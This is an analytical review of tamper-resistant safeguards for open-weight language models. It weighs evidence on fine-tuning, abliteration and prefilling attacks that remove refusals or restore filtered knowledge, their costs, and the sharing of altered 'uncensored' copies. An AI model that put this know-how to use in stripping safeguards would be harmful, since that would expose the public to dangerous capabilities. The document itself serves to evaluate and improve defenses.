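| Starting point | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Already trained on the task | 0 |
| Never trained on the task | About 75 |
| Trained on the task, then scrubbed of it | About 252 |
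| Random weights | More than 1,000 |

The scrubbed model needed 252 steps and the unprotected model needed 0, so the ratio between them is undefined. It needed about 3.4 times as many steps as a model that had never learned the task, but this comparison is approximate because that model was worse at the abilities scrubbing was meant to preserve. The scrubbed model needed at most a quarter as many steps as a model with random weights. The exact share is unknown because the random-weights result is censored.

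The original training of a large model provides another reference point. If the attacker and the developer train the same model, its size cancels out:

(6 × parameters × attack tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × training tokens) = attack tokens ÷ training tokens

The longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance*, at 10,000 steps, used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in the original training. The share of GPU-hours is larger, about 1/460, if each attack took 34 GPU-hours compared with 15,632 for the original training. Either way, the attack used a tiny fraction of the compute needed to build the model. This ratio is more useful than a step count for comparing models of different sizes, but it still omits the costs of data and labor.

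Some very large ratios in this field don't measure the cost of an attack. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with medical content removed, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They report a 7,000-fold slowdown when they removed individual tokens and about 30-fold when they removed whole documents. The first figure means their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. It measures how little the model knew about medicine at release, before any attacker tried to teach it.

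They measured the attacker's side separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model. They compared the results with those for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on a chosen subject. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, and the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. These differences are substantial, but a reader who took 7,000 as the attacker's multiplier would badly overestimate the protection.

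Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training compute, and this share fell fastest with size for RMU. A ratio measured on a small model may therefore overstate how well a large one is protected.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) places safeguards on a scale between two known methods instead. Unlearning alone scores 0, and retraining from scratch on filtered data scores 1:

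robustness = (P − P of unlearning alone) ÷ (P of retraining − P of unlearning alone)

P is the model's performance after an attacker tries to restore the unwanted ability. If the attacker gets the score back to 60% after unlearning alone, 30% after retraining and 45% with a new method, the new method's robustness is 0.5, because it lowers the score half as much as retraining does. The paper also expresses the defender's compute as a share of the training steps that full retraining would take. Its method copies an unlearned model into a partly randomized version of itself, and more randomization increases both robustness and the compute required. A developer can use these measures to decide how much compute to devote to protection, but they don't show whether even a robustness of 1 would deter anyone.

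The resources a defender uses can matter for other methods too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to chosen parameters during training, and reports that the resulting models resist adversarial fine-tuning better than conventionally unlearned ones. It recommends the method where greater safety justifies some loss of computing efficiency.

The cost of building a replacement model caps every ratio of this kind. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which concerns image generators, excludes attackers who train a new model on the protected model's outputs, on the grounds that no safeguard in the weights could in principle stop them. If copying a model this way costs less than training the original did, the copying cost limits how much a safeguard can force an attacker to spend.

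## What independent tests of tamper-resistant safeguards found

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed the safeguard TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in 2024. They wrote in the abstract of their preprint that attackers could not remove it "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the version published at the ICLR 2025 conference. Other teams have since tested TAR and its successors, and their results depend on the attack, the version of the safeguard and the measure of harm.

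### How TAR trains against simulated attackers

A developer using TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. In each round of further training, the developer simulates attackers who fine-tune copies of the model, and measures how harmful each copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would work less well. A second goal keeps the model useful. It should still predict harmless text accurately, and its internal activations on that text should stay close to what they were before. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize:

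λ₁ × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is high when an attacked copy is harmful, and L_retain is high when the original model has become worse at harmless tasks. The two λ values set how much each loss counts. TAR treats each simulated attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so the developer can apply a correction calculated on the attacked copy directly to the original. An exact calculation would instead have to trace how each change to the original weights alters every step of every simulated attack.

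Henderson and colleagues had also trained against simulated fine-tuning, but they tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a very large error in the first few steps of an attack. The error then fell and stayed low, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually held back the simulated attacker for the whole run.

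The finished safeguards were tested against up to 28 attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps, with various learning rates, batch sizes and training algorithms. Many of these attacks were not used in TAR's training. Older safeguards did much worse than TAR. One cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 70.5% to 33.2%, but the attacks brought it back to 60.1% on average.

The main comparison with other safeguards also averaged results over the attacks, whereas an attacker needs only the best one. Suppose that 27 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25%, the level of random guessing, and one restores it to 70%. The average is below 27%, although the safeguard has failed. Tamirisa and colleagues also added some attacks to the test after those attacks had broken intermediate versions of TAR. That is good practice during development, but it means they had adapted the final version to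 part of its test.

### Small changes to the attack

In their paper on the durability of safeguards, Qi, Wei and colleagues examined TAR and an earlier safeguard, RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave little information that fine-tuning could use. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning attacks with small changes, such as different training settings or a new random seed, which alters chance elements like the order of the training examples. Protection that had looked durable could then disappear. They concluded that tests can easily lead people to overestimate such safeguards, and urged researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-tested conditions.

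Random variation helps the attacker more than it may appear. If an attack works with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works with only one seed in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. A tester who tries a single seed would probably report that the safeguard held.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, later tested both RepNoise and TAR against the same fine-tuning attack. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and BeaverTails, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of requests with no added safeguard, 75.8% with RepNoise and 50.4% with TAR. With three other safeguards, Booster, Vaccine and SEAM, it succeeded on 71.8%, 56.8% and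 73.4%, respectively. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR model, so they tested the method rather than the weights that Tamirisa and colleagues released.

Newer safeguards have similar problems. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers still test most defenses against malicious fine-tuning with fixed attacks that ignore the defense, and that the defenses fail once attackers adapt.

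The work by Qi and colleagues, which appeared in December 2024, may have caused the change in TAR's abstract, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The closest published link is a remark by Hossain and colleagues, who cite Qi and colleagues when they write that unreliable testing has led to "contested and overturned conclusions" but do not mention the abstract. Tamirisa and colleagues also narrowed their threat model. In the preprint, a reasonable attacker might run 1,000 to 5,000 steps, while the example in the revised version is 500. Better evidence, a stricter reviewer or further tests by the TAR team could each have led to both changes.

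TAR's original claim is broken under the claim rule, and the revision effectively withdraws it. The revised claim is harder to judge because small changes in the settings can matter more than the number of steps. TAR is not broken under the baseline rule, since fine-tuning succeeded about a third less often than on the model without TAR. It is broken under the feasibility rule because an ordinary attack still worked on half of the harmful requests. A graded judge would credit TAR with a real improvement but could not express it as a reliable number of steps.

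RepNoise did much worse. Its gain of 0.8 percentage points is hardly distinguishable from no safeguard, so RepNoise is broken under the baseline and feasibility rules, and its graded score in this test is close to zero. Tamirisa and colleagues had also found that it was not robust to their attacks. Under the claim rule, the verdict depends on whether RepNoise's claim covered ordinary variations in fine-tuning. A claim that excluded them would be of little use for an open-weight model, because attackers can change the settings.

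### The estimate of several hundred steps

Casper and colleagues generalized from cases like these in their review of open-weight risk management. They observed that papers proposing safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while second-party tests support resistance to only several hundred. Many later papers compare their results with this figure or a similar one.

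The figure summarizes attacks that other teams had already published. Those attacks used different models, batch sizes and definitions of success, so "several hundred steps" is only a rough order of magnitude.

The estimate may well be right, but the sources that agree on it are overlapping summaries of a small literature, so their agreement also adds less support than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues repeat the estimate in a paper that Casper co-wrote. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, similarly write that a few hundred steps can undo safeguards added after a model's original training. Casper co-wrote one of the three papers they cite for this.

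The two figures Casper and colleagues contrast are also different kinds of limit. Authors who report 5,000 steps usually mean that their own attacks had not succeeded by then, while a second party who reports 300 means that some attack had succeeded by that point. Both can be true of the same safeguard, but the second figure better indicates what a real attacker has to do. Second-party results can still make the field look worse than it is if researchers are more likely to publish successful attacks or choose safeguards that look weak.

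By this estimate, a typical safeguard in the review is broken under the claim rule if it was claimed to withstand thousands of steps. It may still pass the baseline rule, since a handful of steps can remove ordinary refusals, as Tamirisa and colleagues note. It is broken under the feasibility rule because several hundred steps on a small model take very little compute. Under the graded rule, going from a handful of steps to several hundred is an improvement of one or two orders of magnitude, less than many of the original papers implied.

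### The same attacks on 21 models

TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, avoids some of these difficulties by testing many models in the same way. It covers nine attacks and 21 open-weight models, five of which have added safeguards. Two of the attacks simulate harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model, and one alters internal activations instead of weights. Each score is the most harmful result, usually from 40 trials, that stays within the 10% limit on lost general ability.

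The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was. The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller experiment. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same type of attack.

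The benchmark summarizes each model with two numbers. If H(a) is the highest acceptable harmfulness score found with attack a, then:

worst case = largest H(a) over all nine attacks

average = mean of H(a) over the malicious attacks

Hossain and colleagues say that the average reflects how much searching an attacker might need to do. This is only partly true, because each H(a) is usually already the best of 40 trials. A high average shows that most kinds of attack can work, so an attacker does not need to search for one that does, but it does not show how many settings the attacker would have to try within each kind. A model that fails on the second trial could have the same average as one that fails on the fortieth.

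The comparison below uses versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful requests close together, so that it cannot answer them in detail. The averages come from a second automatic evaluator, a small model trained to reproduce the main evaluator's scores.

| Version | Worst case, main evaluator | Average, second evaluator | General ability before the attack |
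|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 0.88 | 0.76 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.70 | About 45% |
| TAR | About 0.76 | 0.41 | 18% |

With the main evaluator, CRL and the undefended model both averaged 0.85, so CRL's small advantage may come from the choice of evaluator. TAR has a clearer advantage, especially on average. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The other three safeguarded versions, ReFAT, Representation Routing and LAT, refused about 9% to 13%, and Hossain and colleagues found they generally failed to reduce harmfulness.

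TAR made the model much less capable. It scored 18% on a test with ten options per question, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Some of this loss was due to formatting, since 22% of the model's responses didn't answer with a letter, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%, still far below the others. Less capable models also tend to give vaguer harmful answers, which lowers their harmfulness scores even if they refuse no more often. Hossain and colleagues found that a very small Qwen3 model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for a larger one, although the two refused about equally often. TAR's higher refusal rate suggests that it does protect the model, but the harmfulness score probably exaggerates how much.

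Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published safeguards to three models themselves. With Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, average harmfulness after an attack stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models trained to follow instructions. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general ability from around 40% to under 10%, yet average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. The team's version of TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

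The safeguards' developers could object that many of these tests go beyond what they claimed. RSN-Tune is meant to protect against harmless fine-tuning, and CRL against malicious prompts and altered activations. Several other safeguards assume that harmful examples make up only a small part of the training data, as they might when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's website. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster for this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the strong attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

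Under the claim rule, the verdict depends on what each safeguard was designed to stop. Malicious fine-tuning does not break CRL's claim, because CRL was not designed to stop it, but a safeguard meant to resist determined attackers does fail. Under the baseline rule, most of the safeguards are broken because they performed about as well as no safeguard. TAR did better than an undefended model, though few people who needed a capable assistant would choose it. Under the feasibility rule, all of them are broken. A graded judge would record almost no benefit against a strong attack for most of them, a modest benefit for TAR, and a large benefit for Booster on one model against a weak attack.

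Two abstracts of TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, give different impressions of its results. The one on FAR.AI's website highlights a safeguard called Triplet as a leading defense. Triplet appears to be another name for CRL, which trains with a triplet loss. The abstract of the conference version says that current tamper-resistant safeguards largely fail. Both statements could be true, because the best of several safeguards can still protect very little.

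### Safeguards that rest on missing knowledge

TamperBench focuses on safeguards that teach a model to refuse. A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the training data. They reasoned that attackers would find it much harder to extract knowledge the model never had. The filtered models kept their other abilities and, according to the paper, resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning.

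Maiwald and colleagues do not dispute the step count, but they present the result less favorably, saying that an attacker needs up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance and could do so for less than $100. They interpret the roughly 17 hours on two processors reported in *Deep Ignorance* as the total for four runs, so each run would take nearly 10 processor-hours and cost about $50. This estimate applies to an attacker who already has suitable training data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Attackers may also be able to skip fine-tuning and supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, since the model may still be able to use it.

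*Deep Ignorance* is unbroken under the claim rule, since its claim was about steps and tokens and Maiwald and colleagues accept both numbers. It also does well under the baseline rule. Maiwald and colleagues call strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far and say that undoing it takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing safeguards added later. Under the feasibility rule, it is broken if the attacker has the data. If collecting the data costs tens of thousands of dollars, the verdict depends on where the judge sets the limit of ordinary resources. Under the graded rule, it is the strongest safeguard discussed so far, and much of the attacker's cost may come from getting the data.

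Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the same idea on specialized biological models. They trained models with the design of ESM-2, a family of protein language models that learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some already filter out viral data. According to AISI's summary of the work, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for releasing weights openly.

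Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They then compared the models' predictions of mutations' effects with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. Filtering out all viral proteins removed much of the benefit of a larger model for predictions about those proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The gains on other proteins were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

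Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models were most accurate. It was also the only family tested for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the largest filtered model had become worse at predicting mutations. An average loss across all viral proteins can therefore hide families for which the filter changed little.

Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance at every size. The two smallest models had recovered by the first measurement, at 500 steps. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took between 14 and 24 × 10^18 operations, which Maiwald and colleagues price at $47 to $79. The usual formula converts this into tokens and steps:

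tokens = operations ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^9) ≈ 0.8 to 1.3 billion

steps = tokens ÷ 262,144 ≈ 3,000 to 5,000

A developer could truthfully advertise such a model as resisting about 3,000 steps of fine-tuning. Each step processed eight times as many tokens as a full step in the longest *Deep Ignorance* runs, and the whole attack still cost less than $80.

The larger models also needed more data to recover their ability to predict viral sequences, even though all the models had originally trained on the same amount. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in models trained on ordinary text. Maiwald and colleagues think the extra data needed could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. This is possible, but the trend is uncertain because they trained each model only once and measured the largest at only four points during recovery.

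The price also leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but say it may not be reasonable in other domains. Their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, and nobody has established how changes in those scores relate to the risk of real harm. They tried only one type of fine-tuning, so cheaper attacks may exist.

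AISI describes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". That claim passes the claim rule because it includes the weakness. These results would count heavily against a developer's claim that filtering was sufficient protection against a determined attacker. Under the baseline rule, the filter is not broken, because the released model is less capable with viral proteins. Under the feasibility rule, it is broken at a cost of $80 or less. A graded judge would record a small cost that increases with model size, and a higher cost wherever the attacker cannot easily obtain the missing data.

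### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Rating a safeguard by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to break it is of little use if attackers can avoid fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested two known attacks that require no training. Abliteration removes a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. Prefilling makes the model continue an answer that already begins cooperatively.

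The main targets were TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed so that learning harmful behavior damages the model's general ability. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no attack, then the highest share with either attack or both combined.

| Set of harmful requests | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
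| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

The abstract reports an increase from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from a smaller model with TAR. The "below 10%" figure is not right in every case, because TAR's success rate on HarmBench was already 29% before any attack. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which appears to be the ICML 2026 version of the same work, gives the upper end as 97%.

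TAR's results are also inconsistent within the paper. For the full abliteration search, the main results list success rates of 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, but an analysis of smaller searches lists 68% and 77%. In the separate comparison of five safeguards, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests with TAR, compared with 26% in the main results. Differences in how Kuo and colleagues trained or tested the models may explain this last gap. TAR seems to resist these attacks better than SEAM does, but the attacks' exact success rate against it is much less certain than it appears in the table.

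The headline figures also depend on repeated attempts. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variations of abliteration and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. A single random variation succeeded on only 4% to 5% of requests against SEAM. But an attacker can use earlier attempts to choose better variations. Ten variations chosen on a separate set of requests achieved 85% of the full search's success on average, across both safeguards and all three sets. The attack therefore takes little effort, though more than a single success rate might imply.

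Abliteration also left general ability mostly intact. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the SEAM model's score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, and the TAR model's rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. The original model scored 68.0%, so TAR itself had lowered the score by 20.6 points before the attack.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another ICML 2026 paper, found the same weakness in three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, whose developers had built safety into its original training. Harmful responses increased substantially under attacks on prompts and on internal representations. The SafeLM result suggests that a safeguard can't be assumed to resist such attacks just because it was built in during the original training. Kuo and colleagues argue that robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge, because a model that merely refuses to answer still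 contains that knowledge.

Whether these attacks disprove a claim about fine-tuning depends on how broadly one reads the claim. Read narrowly, "Attackers cannot remove this safeguard in hundreds of fine-tuning steps" does not cover attackers who take no steps, so these attacks break neither TAR nor SEAM. The narrow reading seems fair for SEAM, whose mechanism works only when somebody tries to train the model.

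Tamirisa and colleagues defined TAR's attacker as someone with unrestricted access to the weights, and tampering as any attack that directly changes them. In the experiments by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration permanently edits the weights, so it falls within that threat model even though it involves no fine-tuning. Prefilling falls outside it because it leaves the weights unchanged. Athalye and colleagues hold that a defense must resist future attacks within its threat model. By that standard, abliteration breaks TAR's broader claim to be tamper-resistant. It does not disprove the abstract's claim about how many fine-tuning steps TAR withstands, or the claim that TAR is more robust than earlier safeguards.

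Kuo and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness by simulating abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, this reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% on its own, from 80% to 64% with SEAM, and from 76% to 55% with TAR. On the Llama model, the fix alone left fine-tuning as effective as before. Adding it to TAR produced the best combined result, with success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration.

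Under the claim rule, SEAM's claim about fine-tuning survives these attacks, while TAR's survives only if a reader gives more weight to the abstract's wording than to the paper's threat model. Both pass the baseline rule because they beat the undefended model in the main comparison, TAR by a wide margin and SEAM by a small one. Both are broken under the feasibility rule. The graded rule is based on the lowest cost at which an attacker can get a harmful answer, so a safeguard that adds thousands of fine-tuning steps gets almost no credit for them when an attacker can get the same answer without fine-tuning.

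## Whether the added cost lasts once weights are public

If one person removes an open-weight model's safeguard and posts the altered copy online, nobody else has to repeat the work. The feasibility rule and the graded rule differ most on this point. A supporter of the feasibility rule needs only one capable attacker who shares the copy to call the defense broken, while a supporter of the graded rule counts how many attackers could not have removed the safeguard themselves.

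### Costs paid once and costs paid at every use

An attacker usually has to run a new search for each image to fool an image classifier, but has to alter a model's weights only once, because copying the resulting file takes almost no effort.

People can also share some inputs, such as universal jailbreaks. But a company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak once it notices it, so the next attacker has to search for another. A developer can't do this for a model on someone else's computer.

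For a shared copy of an altered model, the average cost is:

cost per user = F ÷ u + s

F is the cost of making the alteration, u is the number of people who use the copy, and s is what each of them spends on finding, downloading and running it. If the alteration costs $25,000 and 5,000 people use the copy, each user's share of that cost, F ÷ u, is $5.

Suppose a safeguard has raised F from $250 to $25,000, and that s is $20.

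| Users of the copy | Cost per user without the safeguard | Cost per user with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $270 | $25,020 | 93 times |
| 10 | $45 | $2,520 | 56 times |
| 100 | $22.50 | $270 | 12 times |
| 5,000 | $20.05 | $25 | 1.25 times |

A judge who considered only a lone attacker would conclude that the safeguard increases cost 93-fold. With 5,000 users, the increase is 25%. Even 25% is too high if one person pays the full cost and gives the copy away, because the safeguard then adds no cost for anyone else.

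What matters then is whether anyone who can afford the alteration will also publish it. If N people can afford it, and each would share the result with probability q, independently of the others:

chance of a public copy = 1 − (1 − q)^N

In the earlier attacker-budget example with a mixed population, the safeguard cut the number of people who could pay from 400 to 30. If q is 5%, a public copy is almost certain with 400 such people and has a 79% chance of appearing with 30. The safeguard therefore excludes 92.5% of lone attackers but would prevent a public copy only about a fifth of the time. At a price only three people could pay, the chance of a public copy would fall to 14%.

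A high attack cost can still protect an open-weight model, but mainly by reducing the number of people who might publish an altered copy. A graded score based on a single attacker's cost doesn't measure this effect.

### Who shares altered models, and who trusts them

By July 2026, Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), published that November, attributes the count to Transformer, an AI news site. Uploaders choose the labels, so the total may include near-duplicates and models that still refuse many requests. The total also doesn't show how soon after each model's release the first altered copy appeared.

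The count is good evidence that people share altered models when the alteration takes little money or work. It is weaker evidence about expensive alterations, because most of these models probably had only ordinary refusal training. Someone who would share a model that took an afternoon to alter might not share one that cost $25,000 to alter.

People who share models with their refusals removed need not want to help criminals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that most demand for such models comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in giving the models away but accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. If Weidmann is right, q is higher than it would be among attackers alone, and N includes researchers and companies with large budgets.

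Some people may publish an unsafe copy without knowing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose, accidentally weakens its safeguards, and then posts the result. An attacker who downloads that copy does not have to weaken the safeguards themselves. A safeguard that resists only mild fine-tuning could still prevent such accidents, but the feasibility rule does not count this benefit.

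Hosting sites can make copies harder to find. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight language model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. According to 何, the uploader still had other versions on the site, including one that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Removing a listing also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

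Would-be users have some reason to distrust the models they find. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a scan of all 3,273,389 public models on the site in November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, including two "uncensored" ones from a single account that each contained a hidden Windows program. Five is a tiny share, however, and the five files had been downloaded 2,428 times before the site disabled them. Some of those downloads may have been automatic, but the number suggests that distrust does not deter everyone.

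The effect of distrust can be added to the earlier example. Suppose that half of the people who cannot afford to alter the model themselves would find and trust a public copy. Without the safeguard, 400 of the 1,000 would-be attackers can pay, and 300 of the other 600 use a copy, for a total of 700. With the safeguard, 30 can pay, and there is a 79% chance that a copy is available to half of the remaining 970:

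30 + 0.79 × 0.5 × 970 ≈ 410

The safeguard reduces the expected number of capable attackers by about 41%, compared with 92.5% if nobody shares. A 41% reduction would be well worth having, but the inputs are invented and the result depends heavily on q.

### Attacks that AI models carry out

The cost of the first alteration may also fall as AI models take over the work. The best-documented evidence concerns image classifiers. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language models could break published defenses without human help. From 612,495 papers, they selected 211 that proposed sufficiently different defenses and came with code. They got the code running for 46 of these, which gave them 51 implementations because some papers had more than one. They added 24 tidier implementations from a self-study course.

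For each defense, the language model could use the code and had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed limit on pixel changes. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The paper set no limit on attempts, running time or spending, as the feasibility rule would recommend, but it encouraged researchers to report all three.

Coding agents built for other tasks broke none of the defenses. An agent designed for the task, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 course exercises. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the exercises but only 6 of the research implementations by the paper's main count.

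Messy code accounted for many of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research implementations into a form that the rest of the attack could use. No model broke any of the 16 that relied on an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. These obstacles are unlikely to last, because they depend on the attacker's programming ability rather than the strength of the defenses.

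Published attacks had already broken some of the defenses, and the models' training data might have included those attacks. This probably did not raise the scores much, since giving a model the earlier attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published a conference version of AutoAdvExBench with higher scores in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and a combination of agents broke 37%. Far more capable models have appeared since then, so these scores are a historical starting point and don't show what attackers can automate in late 2026.

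The attacks were already cheap. Using the language model cost an average of $0.51 per defense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, which broke three research implementations. The cost per success was therefore about:

Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 51 × $0.51 ÷ 6 ≈ $4.30

o1: 51 × $3.74 ÷ 3 ≈ $64

These figures exclude the researchers' work in designing the agent and getting the defenses to run. But the agent only has to be designed once, and anyone can reuse the design on the next defense.

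Two other projects automated attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised new attacks on models whose weights they could inspect. These attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods and also worked on other models and tasks. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants to examine three recent defenses against prompt injection and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

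Both projects attacked models through their inputs. Automation may work just as well for tampering, because an agent can also measure a model's harmfulness and general ability after each attempt and keep whatever works. The results here don't show how much automation would lower the cost of attacking a tamper-resistant safeguard. In the earlier hypothetical budget of $30,080, labor cost $6,000, so automating nine-tenths of it would lower the total by only 18%. The total would fall much further only if AI models also produced the specialist training data.

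### What an altered copy can still do

A shared copy is useful to an attacker only if it remains capable. To measure this, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by how often it complies with harmful requests:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The "safety gap" is the increase in a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate when someone removes the safeguards. For example, a model with 70% accuracy that complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 3.5%. If an alteration lowers its accuracy to 65% but raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to about 62%, and the lost accuracy has little effect. The measure is crude, since a model that guessed on four-choice questions and complied with every request would score 25%.

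In tests on models from two families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that abliteration, which needs no training, preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did. An attacker therefore does not always have to accept a less capable model to avoid the work of training.

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is a study of altering open-weight models while losing no more than a tenth on one general test. The Russian technology site 3DNews described this in August 2026 as altering models without loss of ability. A larger loss of ability can make an altered model useless to an attacker, but it protects people less once copies are public, because users can ignore the bad copies and share the best one.

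OpenAI tested an expensive attack on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The project involved more than removing refusals, so the budget is not an estimate of what that step alone cost.

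To add new abilities, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on biology tasks, web browsing, and exercises they wrote on finding errors in laboratory protocols. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it still could not match human experts at debugging protocols. This supports the view that adding abilities a model never learned can be much harder than removing its refusals.

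A second comparison is less informative. OpenAI roughly halved the text in several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker therefore might not quickly gain much by restoring the biology text. But halving the text may simply have removed very little knowledge, leaving little to restore. Stricter filtering has had larger effects, although restoring the lost performance in a protein model cost less than $80 when the data were public.

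People can share a model with an added ability as easily as one with its refusals removed. If someone spent $1 million teaching a model dangerous skills and 5,000 people used it, the cost would be $200 per user. The protection would come from the small number of people able to spend $1 million. Some of them, such as a government weapons program, would also have strong reasons to keep the result secret, so both N and q would be low.

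### Whether defenders can use the delay

Even if someone eventually publishes an altered copy, defenders may benefit from the time before it appears. Suppose software companies need 12 months to fix the flaws a new model could exploit, and a safeguard delays the first public copy by 4 months. If the companies start work when the model is released, attackers have 8 months to exploit the remaining flaws. If they wait until the copy appears, attackers have the full 12 months, and the delay has only postponed the harm.

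The delay also ends if another model with the same ability and weaker safeguards becomes available:

useful delay = shorter of (time until a public altered copy, time until an equivalent model)

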